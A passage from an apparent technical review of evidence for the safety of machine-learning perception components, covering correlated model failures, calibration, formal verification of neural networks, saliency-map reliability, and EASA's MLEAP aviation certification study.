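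*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two measures of overlap between models' errors. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong if at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer if both are wrong. Two detectors that both miss a pedestrian have necessarily made the same mistake, so error agreement is always 100% for such misses, and engineers need to quote joint failure instead. For the two networks above that are both wrong on 7% of images, joint failure is 7 in 13, or 54%, compared with 5% for independent networks.

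Object detection also needs its own way of scoring, because one image may contain many objects. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) give the example of two detectors examining a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Older measures give this picture a score of zero, because neither detector got everything right. Nagao and Machida instead calculate the share of objects that at least one detector gets right (two-thirds here) and the share that both get right (one-third). Any rule for combining the detectors must perform between those limits.

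The upper limit is useful in a safety case because no voting rule can recover a pedestrian whom every detector misses. Nagao and Machida tested their scores on detectors and cameras only in a driving simulator, so the method still needs a trial on real streets. The scores also give every object in an image the same weight, so a distant parked car counts as much as a child at the kerb.

All these measures require someone to label the right answers, which nobody does while a car is driving. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement for language models by presenting two models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody has to look up which claim is false. But if both accept only the false claim, the method misses the error. It therefore gives only a minimum for the rate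 of shared errors, not the maximum that a safety case needs.

The gap in evidence on model diversity has narrowed since Schwalbe and Schels described it in 2020. Engineers can now measure how often detectors make the same mistakes on labelled images, and the results are good reason not to assume that detectors fail independently. Engineers still lack a tested way to make detectors independent enough to meet a strict target, and a measure that links shared misses to the harm they could cause.

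### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that among 1,000 detections with a confidence of 90%, about 900 are correct. To measure calibration, engineers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

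calibration error = Σ (n_g / n) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group *g* and n is the total number of answers.

A low calibration error is evidence only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose that, of the detections with 90% confidence, 95% are correct in daylight and 60% at dusk. If six in seven of the test images show daylight, 90% are correct overall and the calibration looks perfect. In November, when half of the encounters might happen at dusk, only about 78% of those detections would be correct, although the car would still assign them 90% confidence.

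A model's accuracy can vary widely between conditions. *ImageNet-X* (2022) labels photographs with 16 factors, such as darkness, style and whether something hides part of the object, and divides the error rate on images with each factor by the overall error rate. For a widely used vision transformer with an average accuracy of 84%, this ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for unusual textures, partly hidden objects and unusual subcategories, so the model was right on only about two-thirds of those images. The factors that mattered also depended on the object. Hiding part of a snake caused errors, while the problems for dogs were differences between breeds and having several objects in the picture. A team therefore cannot safely apply a list of difficult conditions from a study of cars to pedestrians.

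These are associations in existing photographs, and partly hidden objects may be difficult for other reasons. They also concern accuracy, not confidence. If a detector's confidence fell with its accuracy, the car could slow down or hand control to the driver. But Mohseni and colleagues report that the probabilities from complex networks do not fully represent uncertainty and cannot guarantee that a system will predict its own failures.

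Gorbett and colleagues recently tested how well an error detector works when conditions change. They trained it to find shared errors among claims that two language models had both accepted. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on data sets it had not seen, losing roughly half of its advantage over guessing. Monitors for pedestrian detectors may degrade more or less than this, but a team should not assume that a monitor's score in one city will hold in another.

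Another kind of monitor checks whether the input is unfamiliar, without using the network's confidence. It can record how strongly the training images activated the network's neurons, then raise an alarm if a new image produces a pattern far from all the recorded ones. The alarm distance is hard to choose because a short one may make the monitor reject people whom the detector has correctly found, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did with the construction worker, while a longer one lets more unfamiliar images through.

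A team can measure false alarms because it has plenty of ordinary images. Misses are harder to measure because, as Tambon and colleagues argued, no test collection can represent everything unfamiliar.

In Kläs and colleagues' stop-sign example, half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany, and a GPS check catches 99% of those. The check therefore catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases, which raises the acceptable failure rate in testing from about 0.0021 to about 0.0025. The improvement is modest, but an assessor can follow every step. The check works because engineers can define a border in advance, and it would not help with other out-of-scope cases, such as a carnival costume.

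Confidence scores and error detectors can now supply some of the missing evidence for conditions that a team has tested. A calibration result may not hold in new conditions, because it was measured on a different mix of images from the one the car encounters. Evidence is still missing for unfamiliar inputs. Many detectors exist, but there is no accepted method for showing how often one would miss an input that puts a pedestrian's life at risk.

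## Evidence from analysing the model itself

Tests show only what a network did with the images it received. Engineers can also analyse the network's weights, which may show what it would do with images that nobody has collected. Three of the gaps Schwalbe and Schels listed in 2020 concern this kind of evidence: solvers, expert knowledge and model inspection.

### Proving a property of two neurons

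A tiny network can show how a proof works. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses one with two hidden neurons, and this example is a variation on it. The input *x* is a car's position in metres from the middle of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. One neuron calculates max(0, x), the other calculates max(0, −x), and the network adds the two. The output is therefore the car's distance from the middle, whichever side it is on.

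Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5 when the car is within 1 metre of the middle. Engineers could test a thousand positions and still not know about those in between, but a proof covers every position. Tracking only the range of each neuron, as described earlier, shows that the output is at most 2, which isn't enough to prove the requirement. Examining cases shows that it is at most 1, because one of the neurons always outputs 0.

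Bounding each function with a straight line gives the same answer without considering separate cases. Between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) never rises above the line (1 + *x*)/2, and max(0, −*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every *x*, so the requirement holds.

The lines succeed where the ranges fail because they record how both neurons depend on the same input. In a larger network, the bounds from lines are usually somewhat loose, so the leading tools calculate them first and split into cases only where they are not tight enough. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every method will probably be very slow on some networks.

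### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

Before Reluplex, dedicated verification tools could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the 45 networks of a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed. They proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Five of their queries ran out of time, and one set of 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total.

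Tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including the five that Reluplex had failed to solve, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

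The winner's results varied widely from one benchmark to another:

| Task | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
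| Classifiers trained to be provably robust, chosen partly for difficulty | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, about 1 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. Some queries about the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, while the far smaller transformers contain operations that are harder to bound. The overall share of 94% also does not predict the result for a carmaker's network, because researchers proposed the benchmarks, entrants voted on which to include in the main track, and some proposers had removed queries that were too easy.

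The last row is the most discouraging result for pedestrian detection, because no tool proved a single property for real photographs of German road signs. Engineers can study the 36 counterexamples and retrain the network, but a safety case needs evidence for a positive claim.

The first row provides the best argument for formal verification. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a range of inputs corresponds to a set of real encounters. An assessor can read the property, decide whether it matters for safety and place the proof directly under a claim. The same is true of a benchmark from the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Seven tools solved all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Each proof rules out every exception to the property, which no sample of test flights could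 do.

### When the tool or the arithmetic is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check, so an assessor has to know how far to trust the tool that produced the proof.

The competition penalised its winner once, but it penalised the fourth-place tool, NeuralSAT, 94 times for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Such mistakes could go unnoticed in the vision transformer benchmark. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have been right, but the proposers had removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could also have scored 100%. Ladner and colleagues repeat the proposers' warning that this benchmark may not reveal such faults. Other benchmarks include queries with known answers, and an engineer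 choosing a tool should give those results more weight.

The tool in second place, vibecheck, solved 3,108 queries with no recorded penalties. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. A safety case would still have to justify relying on the software, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Ladner and colleagues say a better long-term solution is to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

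Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in the car. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A computer using double precision that adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order gets 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 1 if it adds the two large numbers first. A graphics processor may add a neuron's inputs in a different order from the computer on which engineers ran the solver.

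Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They designed these networks to fool verifiers, and a detector trained in the normal way is unlikely to behave like this by accident. A team could also leave a margin, for example by proving that the output stays below 1.4 when the limit is 1.5, but it would still have to show that rounding errors in the car's hardware cannot exceed the margin. Hawkins and colleagues left this claim undeveloped in AMLAS, where it appears as the claim that the mathematical model behind a proof matches the deployed network.

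### A proof about pixels and a claim about fog

Most proofs about images let each pixel change independently by a small amount. Fog changes the pixels by a large amount, but in a coordinated way. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe uniform haze with a simple formula:

new pixel = (1 − ε) · old pixel + ε · haze colour

Here ε is the density of the haze, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a solid block of colour. With white haze at a density of 0.1, a dark pixel of shade 20 becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 255 = 43.5, a change of 23.5 shades. A proof that covers changes of up to 2 shades doesn't apply to this image. Engineers could have the solver check changes of up to 24 shades, but because each pixel can change independently, the set would include vast numbers of speckled images that no camera would produce. The solver would probably find a counterexample among these, so the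 engineers still wouldn't know how the model handles haze.

The formula avoids this because the solver has only one unknown, ε, instead of thousands of pixels. DeepCert uses it to find the lowest haze density at which a network misreads a sign. In one example, the first of two small networks withstood less pixel noise than the second (0.002 compared with 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1) but more haze (a density of 0.62 compared with 0.53). An engineer who chose between them by pixel noise would pick the network that does worse in haze on that image.

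In this experiment, a simple search that tested one fog density at a time gave the same limit as the solver for all 30 images. The solver's proof added only the assurance that no lower density caused a mistake. The formula also ignores that real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones.

Occlusion needs a different description. If a van hides half of a person, the hidden pixels may take almost any value while the rest stay the same. Engineers could set up a solver query in which all the pixels in one patch vary freely, then repeat it for other patches. They would also have to decide how much of the person must remain visible for "pedestrian" to still be the right answer, because a solver cannot determine that.

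### Steering between two photographs

A more recent experiment goes further towards a claim about driving. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied small networks that steer a simulated car. They rendered the road from the same camera position in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended the two images:

x(s) = clear image + s · (degraded image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

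A solver can calculate how far the steering might drift for every value of *s*, including strengths that nobody rendered. On one road, the calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes, whereas testing every combination of ten strengths per position would take 10¹³³ runs.

They also connected the steering error to harm, which most proofs about images leave out. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so the car can drift 0.668 metres from the middle before it leaves the lane. For a small, constant steering error Δδ, the drift after *T* seconds is

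drift = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L)

where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. At 20 miles per hour, this allows an error of 0.012 of the steering range, or about 0.84 degrees. The result depends heavily on *T*, the time for which an error persists before the car corrects it. The published numbers imply a *T* of about 1.85 seconds, and if errors actually lasted twice as long, the allowable error would fall to a quarter. Ghalan and colleagues fitted *T* on a simulated highway and used the same value on another road.

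Checking only the rendered conditions was not enough, because one network's worst case lay at an intermediate strength. This is the best reason to use a solver alongside tests. Without another simulated drive, the method also identified conditions in which a network trained only in clear weather failed.

The weak point is the set of images, because the network may not respond to a blend of a clear image and a foggy one as it would to thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues had abandoned a physical formula for fog that matched the simulator's images fairly well, because the network responded to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They could not include rain, which varies randomly over time. A real car can also rarely photograph the same scene from the same position in two kinds of weather. Their proof therefore covers a well-defined set of simulated blends, and engineers still need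 evidence that these blends resemble real weather.

A generative model can also define the set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a framework in which a network trained to produce changes in weather or lighting feeds its images to the classifier, and the solver analyses the two as one. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the 2026 competition, a benchmark of this kind with slanted handwritten digits produced 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The approach can describe changes such as snow, for which nobody has a simple formula. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include blizzards if it was trained on light snow.

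Even a property that describes a physical change can be too narrow to be useful. In one competition benchmark on small camera movements, the winner proved 93 of 100 queries. The movements were typically a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a car's camera moves when someone closes a door.

The solver gap has narrowed because solvers can now handle much larger networks and many more kinds of property than in 2020. For networks with a few measured inputs, the results can directly support a safety claim. For networks that process camera images of traffic, the difficulty is now describing the right set of images rather than finding a proof, and that problem is still unsolved.

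### Teaching a rule and enforcing it

Engineers know many things about pedestrians that a network may not learn from its training set, such as the rule that every child is a pedestrian. They can build this knowledge into the training objective, the network's architecture or a correction applied to its outputs.

A training penalty for this rule could be max(0, child score − pedestrian score). An image with a child score of 0.8 and a pedestrian score of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.2. Training can remove the penalty by raising the pedestrian score or by lowering the child score to 0.6 or below. If the network lowers both scores to 0.1, the penalty is zero but the network misses the child. A falling penalty is therefore evidence that the scores are consistent, but engineers need a separate test of accuracy.

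A network's architecture can enforce the rule that every child is a pedestrian. If the network calculates scores only for "child" and "adult", and defines the pedestrian score as the larger of the two, the pedestrian score can never be lower than the child score. This follows from the calculation, so it doesn't need testing. The network could still fail to detect a child.

A correction applied after the network has the same strength, but engineers must choose which score to change. When the scores are 0.8 for "child" and 0.6 for "pedestrian", the software can satisfy the rule by raising the pedestrian score or lowering the child score. Only raising the pedestrian score makes the car more likely to brake, so the engineers have to consider the hazard when they choose.

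In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 logical rules of this kind for a data set of road events in driving videos. One rule, for example, is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Existing models often broke the rules. Adding the rules to the training loss could improve the models, but only correcting the outputs guaranteed compliance. This is good evidence that engineers can enforce a large set of rules on a realistic driving task. However, the rules only concern labels that the model already outputs, so they cannot find a pedestrian the model has missed.

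### How far training falls short of a guarantee

The solver competition allows a direct check of networks that researchers trained to follow a rule. One benchmark uses two small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The rule is that rewording a sentence must not change its class. Another model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the benchmark's proposers drew boxes around the numbers for all the rewordings they had generated. During training, they searched these boxes for mistakes and taught the networks to correct them.

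Solvers then checked 1,080 boxes completely. The networks obeyed the rule everywhere in 418 of them and broke it somewhere in the other 662 (61%), even though training had targeted exactly this rule. The 61% figure may overstate the problem, since a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence. But a team that reported only the networks' accuracy on rewordings would not have known about the violations.

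Researchers can also train a network so that a solver will find it easier to verify. They calculate bounds on its outputs during training and penalise bounds loose enough to permit a mistake. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to a pixel | Correct on ordinary images | Proved correct for every permitted change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
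|---|---|---|---|
| 2 shades out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8 shades out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The proofs provide guarantees that no penalty alone can, but with a large loss of accuracy. The network trained for the larger changes is wrong on more than two in five ordinary photographs, and a pedestrian detector with that error rate would be useless. Each guarantee also applies to only one test image. The 66% describes a collection of photographs, so using it to predict behaviour on the street again requires a representative sample.

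Solvers have also become better at checking experts' rules. The competition's new format for properties can compare two runs of the same network, which the old one could not. A rule can therefore state that an output must not fall when a certain input rises. In a new benchmark of such rules for the aircraft networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 queries. This shows that solvers can find violations, but not how common violations are, because the benchmark's proposers chose the queries.

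The strongest argument for using expert knowledge is that a rule built into the architecture or the outputs holds for every image, even one unlike anything in the training data, which few other kinds of evidence about a neural network can match. However, the rules engineers can enforce are mostly about relations between outputs. Schwalbe and Schels's rule about heads needs a network that can detect heads, and a network can miss a head as easily as it can miss a person. The gap in evidence has narrowed for rules about outputs and measured quantities but remains open for rules about what is in the image.

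### Heat maps that ignore the network

A detector may follow all of these rules and still rely on zebra crossings to find pedestrians. Engineers look for such faults with heat maps, which colour each pixel by its apparent influence on the answer. The simplest kind uses gradients. If a network's score were 3 × pixel A + 0.1 × pixel B, A would appear bright and B faint. In a real network the gradients differ from image to image, and many methods modify the calculation to make the map less noisy.

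A cleaner heat map is not necessarily more accurate. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains it should change. Maps from plain gradients and the Grad-CAM method did change, but maps from two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers became random.

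"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports tests on networks trained with randomly shuffled labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn. Some methods still produced convincing maps because they act partly as edge detectors. Such a method can outline a pedestrian in a photograph, which an assessor would probably find reassuring, even if the network doesn't use that outline.

A heat map must pass this test to count as evidence, but a map that depends on the weights may still fail to reveal the fault that matters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by giving networks known faults. The maps could reveal that a network relied on the background, which is the strongest argument for using them on the zebra-crossing problem, but they did not reliably identify wrongly labelled training images. When people had to decide whether a model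 was defective, they relied mainly on its answers rather than the maps.

The researchers in the background experiment also knew what they were looking for, whereas safety engineers may not. Two years later, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps, concept analysis and a method that ranks training images by influence. None was effective when the user did not know the false cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a sound model relied on a false cue.

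These results fit the way engineers would have to use inspection. A team that suspects the model relies on zebra crossings can look for them, but a team that hasn't considered this may assume that a bright patch near a person's feet marks the shoes.

### Checking for concepts

Concept analysis starts from an idea that a person names, such as a crossing. Engineers collect images with and without a crossing and look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. They can then calculate whether moving in that direction raises the network's pedestrian score. Unlike a heat map, this method gives a number for a whole data set, which an assessor could compare with a limit.

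The number can be misleading in two ways. The search may miss a concept that the network does represent, a risk that Schwalbe and Schels's experiment with the digit 3 showed. It may also find the wrong concept: if most images with crossings were taken in cities, the direction may represent "city" instead. Engineers can test for this by adding crossings to images of country roads, but only if they have thought of that alternative.

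Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to connect concepts with formal proof in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They built a map from a classifier's internal numbers to those of a vision-language model, which has learned to associate images with words. Engineers can then write a rule in words and check it with a solver. One such rule is that anything the classifier labels a truck must look more like something with wheels than something with ears. This addresses the problem that had blocked the rule about heads, because nobody has to define a head in pixels.

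But the proof is about the mapped numbers, so it supports a claim about real heads only if the language model recognises heads correctly and the map is accurate. Engineers can establish both only by testing. The researchers demonstrated the method on a classifier of ten kinds of everyday objects and animals. A trial on pedestrians at dusk would be much more informative.

### What inspection can contribute to a safety case

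Inspecting a model is a better way to disprove a claim about it than to prove one. Suppose a heat map suggests that a pedestrian detector relies on crossings. Engineers can edit the crossings out of the photographs and leave the people in. If the detector now misses many of the people, the claim that it uses the right features is false. If nothing changes, the engineers have ruled out one false cue on those photographs.

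A team could turn this into stronger evidence by measuring how well its inspection works. It would train detectors with planted faults, such as relying on crossings, pushchairs or street lamps, and ask inspectors who do not know the faults to find them. If they found all of 29 independently planted faults, the team could claim with 95% confidence that they would find more than 90% of similar ones. That claim may not extend to real faults, which may be subtler than planted ones, but an assessor would still learn far more from a measured detection rate than from a collection of convincing pictures.

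Defenders of inspection can fairly argue that a single heat map might show that a model relies on crossings when its test score does not. Inspection is therefore useful during development, even if it never produces a number that belongs in the final safety argument.

Schwalbe and Schels reported a lack of quantitative methods in 2020. Researchers have since partly addressed it, and they now have experiments that expose unreliable methods. Inspection with provable guarantees, the gap that the survey named, is still missing. A solver can prove a statement about a network's internal numbers, but engineers have no proof that those numbers represent a person rather than a person-shaped shadow on a crossing.

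## How surveys have been used in aviation certification

To get an aviation product approved, a company needs a means of compliance for each requirement, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that the product meets it. A missing method can therefore prevent approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set objectives for learned components before anyone knew how to meet all of them, then commissioned a survey to look for methods. Its work is the clearest example of a survey leading towards proposed rules.

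### Comparing the old standards with machine learning

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first task was a statement of concerns about existing standards, which was due within six months according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page. The committee published the statement on 30 April 2021, as the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) show. EUROCAE calls the document ER-022 and SAE calls it AIR6988.

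According to its abstract, *SAE AIR6988* reviews the standards that engineers use for aircraft software, hardware and whole systems, compares them with a typical machine learning development process, and sets out what a new standard would need. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had compared ISO 26262 with machine learning in a similar way in 2017.

The main concerns appear in a paper by three engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*:

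| Concern | Where the old approach falls short |
|---|---|
| Development standards | They do not cover specifications made of data, or designs based on probability |
| Data-driven development | Engineers cannot write and trace requirements in the usual way |
| Training data | Gaps in the data can lead to unintended behaviour |
| Unintended behaviour | The usual checks are less likely to predict or detect it |
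| Explanations | Designers and users may not be able to interpret what the model does |
| Integration | Conventional systems must work with a component whose performance is a statistical estimate |

Most of these match gaps that the academic surveys reported. The summary does not mention whether redundant models fail independently, although aircraft rely heavily on redundancy.

The committee was looking for places where a standard fails, and a standard may fail to cover training data even though researchers have published dozens of ways to check such data. The statement therefore showed that aviation needed a new standard, but someone still had to find out which methods it could rely on.

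### Learning assurance and the W shape

Meanwhile, EASA had begun working on its own approach with Daedalean, a Swiss AI company. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that their joint study defined a framework called learning assurance, which extends the controls of conventional software development to data and training. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of learning assurance as planned and systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, generalise well enough to new inputs and be robust enough.

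EASA developed the idea in a series of concept papers on what it expects to require. It published the first in December 2021 and issue 2 in March 2024. In an earlier draft, which Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA said the main challenge was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on "unseen operational data".

The concept papers replace the V-shaped development process with a W, which is roughly two Vs joined together:

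1. Engineers work out what the system requires of the learned component and describe its operational domain.
2. They collect, prepare and check the data.
3. They plan the training, train the model and verify it. This completes the first V.
4. They convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and verify that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. They build it into the system, test it against the requirements and check the data and learning process again, independently.

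The second V is needed because engineers usually train a model on powerful computers and then run it on much more limited ones. Szász and colleagues showed that even changing the order of arithmetic operations can invalidate a proof about a network, so evidence about the trained model does not automatically apply to the one in the aircraft.

The W tells engineers when to produce evidence, much as the surveys sorted by development phase do. It does not tell them how.

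### What EASA commissioned

EASA started a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). According to EASA, the 2021 concept paper had identified areas that needed more research, and MLEAP was meant to find "efficient and practicable means of compliance". According to the slides in the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), the project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU. Its partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks.

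The project concentrated on objectives that EASA considered challenging, including these:

| Subject | Objective | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | DM-07, DM-08 | Checks that the data meet their quality requirements and suit the operational domain |
| Generalisation | LM-04 | Numerical guarantees about performance on new inputs |
| Generalisation | LM-14 | A check of those guarantees on test data |
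| Robustness | LM-11 | An analysis of how stable the training is |
| Robustness | LM-12 | Evidence that the trained model is stable under normal conditions |
| Robustness | LM-13 | Evidence that the trained model copes with adverse conditions |

For the data objectives, the team reviewed more than 80 methods and tools. It identified over 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and used them to structure the review. It put the methods it considered applicable into a selection grid and chose about 20 for testing. The team tried methods on small, familiar data sets before moving to larger ones and finally to aviation. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* does not claim that the review is exhaustive. A place in the grid usually led to an experiment, unlike a star in Ashmore and colleagues' tables.

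The project used three aviation tasks, and the models fell short of the target in each:

| Task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions | At most 10% of words wrong | Airbus's model did very well on Airbus's recordings and poorly on others |
| Find damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 61.9% for dents, 41% for lightning strikes |
| Replace the lookup tables of the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu | 100% agreement with the tables | Good, but below 100% |

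The damage detector had very few examples of lightning strikes. One version of the data had 28 training images and three test images of them, compared with 3,659 and 522 for dents. If each test image counts as an independent trial, detecting the strikes in all three would show with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 63% of strikes.

### Testing methods for checking data

The team defined a complete data set as one that sufficiently covers the whole operational domain, and a representative one as having a similar distribution to the real inputs. These aims can conflict, because adding rare cases can make a data set more complete but its distribution less like that of the real inputs. The tables for ACAS Xu are complete because they cover the whole domain, but "clear of conflict" appears in them far more often than the other answers.

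Several methods gave different pictures of the same change. The team added artificially altered photographs to the damage data and examined the result in three ways:

- A plot that reduces each image to a few numbers showed more points packed into a smaller area. The team interpreted this as better completeness and worse representativeness.
- Entropy, which measures how much variation an image contains, rose by a negligible amount for one class, a reasonable amount for another and too much for a third.
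- Neuron coverage followed the same pattern before and after, from which the team concluded that the model had learned nothing from the additions.

These results may all be correct, because each method measures something different. But a company could choose the most favourable result and report that its data had improved. A means of compliance has to prevent that, for example by fixing the method and pass mark before anyone sees the results.

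The team had more success checking for wrong labels with Cleanlab, an open-source package that uses a trained model to look for suspicious examples. In the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, it flagged 120 labelling errors, or 1 in 500. Under the earlier calculation, a pedestrian detector needed labels to be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, so a tool like this could be useful. However, the team found it suitable only for classification, and the damage detector also has to locate each dent. Cleanlab also depends on already having a good model, and the aircraft model was only 75% accurate, compared with 97% for the digit classifier. The MLEAP Consortium concluded that Cleanlab can make human checking cheaper but cannot replace it.

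The team could not measure whether the speech recordings covered enough different instructions, because none of the four methods it tried for turning speech into numbers captured the meaning of the words.

No tested method could isolate the effect of even a few of the 15 factors. The MLEAP Consortium called the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and said it needed rigorous expert analysis. It still found the results encouraging, since few methods had failed outright, and recommended combining the methods. This is sensible advice for improving a data set, but it does not yet give an assessor a way to decide that a data set is complete enough.

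### Why generalisation bounds are often useless

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can perform in use than on its training examples. One of the simplest assumes that training chooses from *N* possible models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model *h* among them satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_train(h) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R(h) is the true error rate, R_train(h) is the error rate on the training examples and *n* is the number of independent examples. *N* matters because training selects a model that does well on these particular examples, and the more models there are to choose from, the more likely one is to do well by luck.

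If a network has *w* weights and stores each in 32 bits, there are at most 2³²ʷ possible models, so ln N is about 22*w*. With δ = 0.05, the square root has these values:

| Weights | Training examples | Possible increase in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 million | 100,000 | 2,884 percentage points |
| 13,000 | 100,000 | 120 percentage points |
| 13,000 | 13 million | 11 percentage points |
| 13,000 | 600 million | 1.6 percentage points |

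The first network is about as large as the pedestrian detector in SMIRK. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the first two bounds are true but useless. Researchers call such bounds vacuous. The network may still generalise well, but this calculation cannot show it.

MLEAP tested more sophisticated bounds (13 or 17 of them, as its slides give both numbers). Some take account of how much the trained model depends on individual examples, or how clearly it separates the classes. The results were much the same. Bounds calculated before training were vacuous for large networks, and those calculated after training were tighter but still too loose for deep networks. Some bounds were tight for small networks with a lot of data. The team also warned that some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a model that looks better by such a measure may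 perform worse on new data.

A separate test set avoids much of the problem. If engineers fix the model before using the test examples, the formula no longer includes *N*, and the possible increase over the test error is √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), where *m* is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples this is 1.2 percentage points, however large the network is. Pai used a two-sided version of this formula to decide how many images to collect for an airport sign detector. The formula is still crude for rare failures, because reducing the possible increase to 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million examples.

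All these formulas also depend on representative examples. Airbus's speech model was trained on recordings from a few French airports and did poorly on recordings from elsewhere in Europe. A tight bound calculated from the French recordings would have been correct for those airports but would not have revealed the poor performance elsewhere.

### Proofs and stability tests

MLEAP compared three kinds of method for the robustness objectives. Statistical methods calculate scores on samples, formal methods prove properties, and empirical methods rely on trials and human judgement. The team considered none sufficient alone and recommended combining them.

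One experiment used a small network that recognises craters in photographs from space. The team used two formal methods to check whether the network's answer would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to one or two shades. These methods enclose the network's possible outputs in shapes called zonotopes or polytopes.

| Largest change to each pixel | Proved stable with zonotopes | Proved stable with polytopes |
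|---|---|---|
| 1 shade | 1,129 of 1,312 images | 1,212 of 1,312 images |
| 2 shades | 72 of 1,312 images | 157 of 1,312 images |

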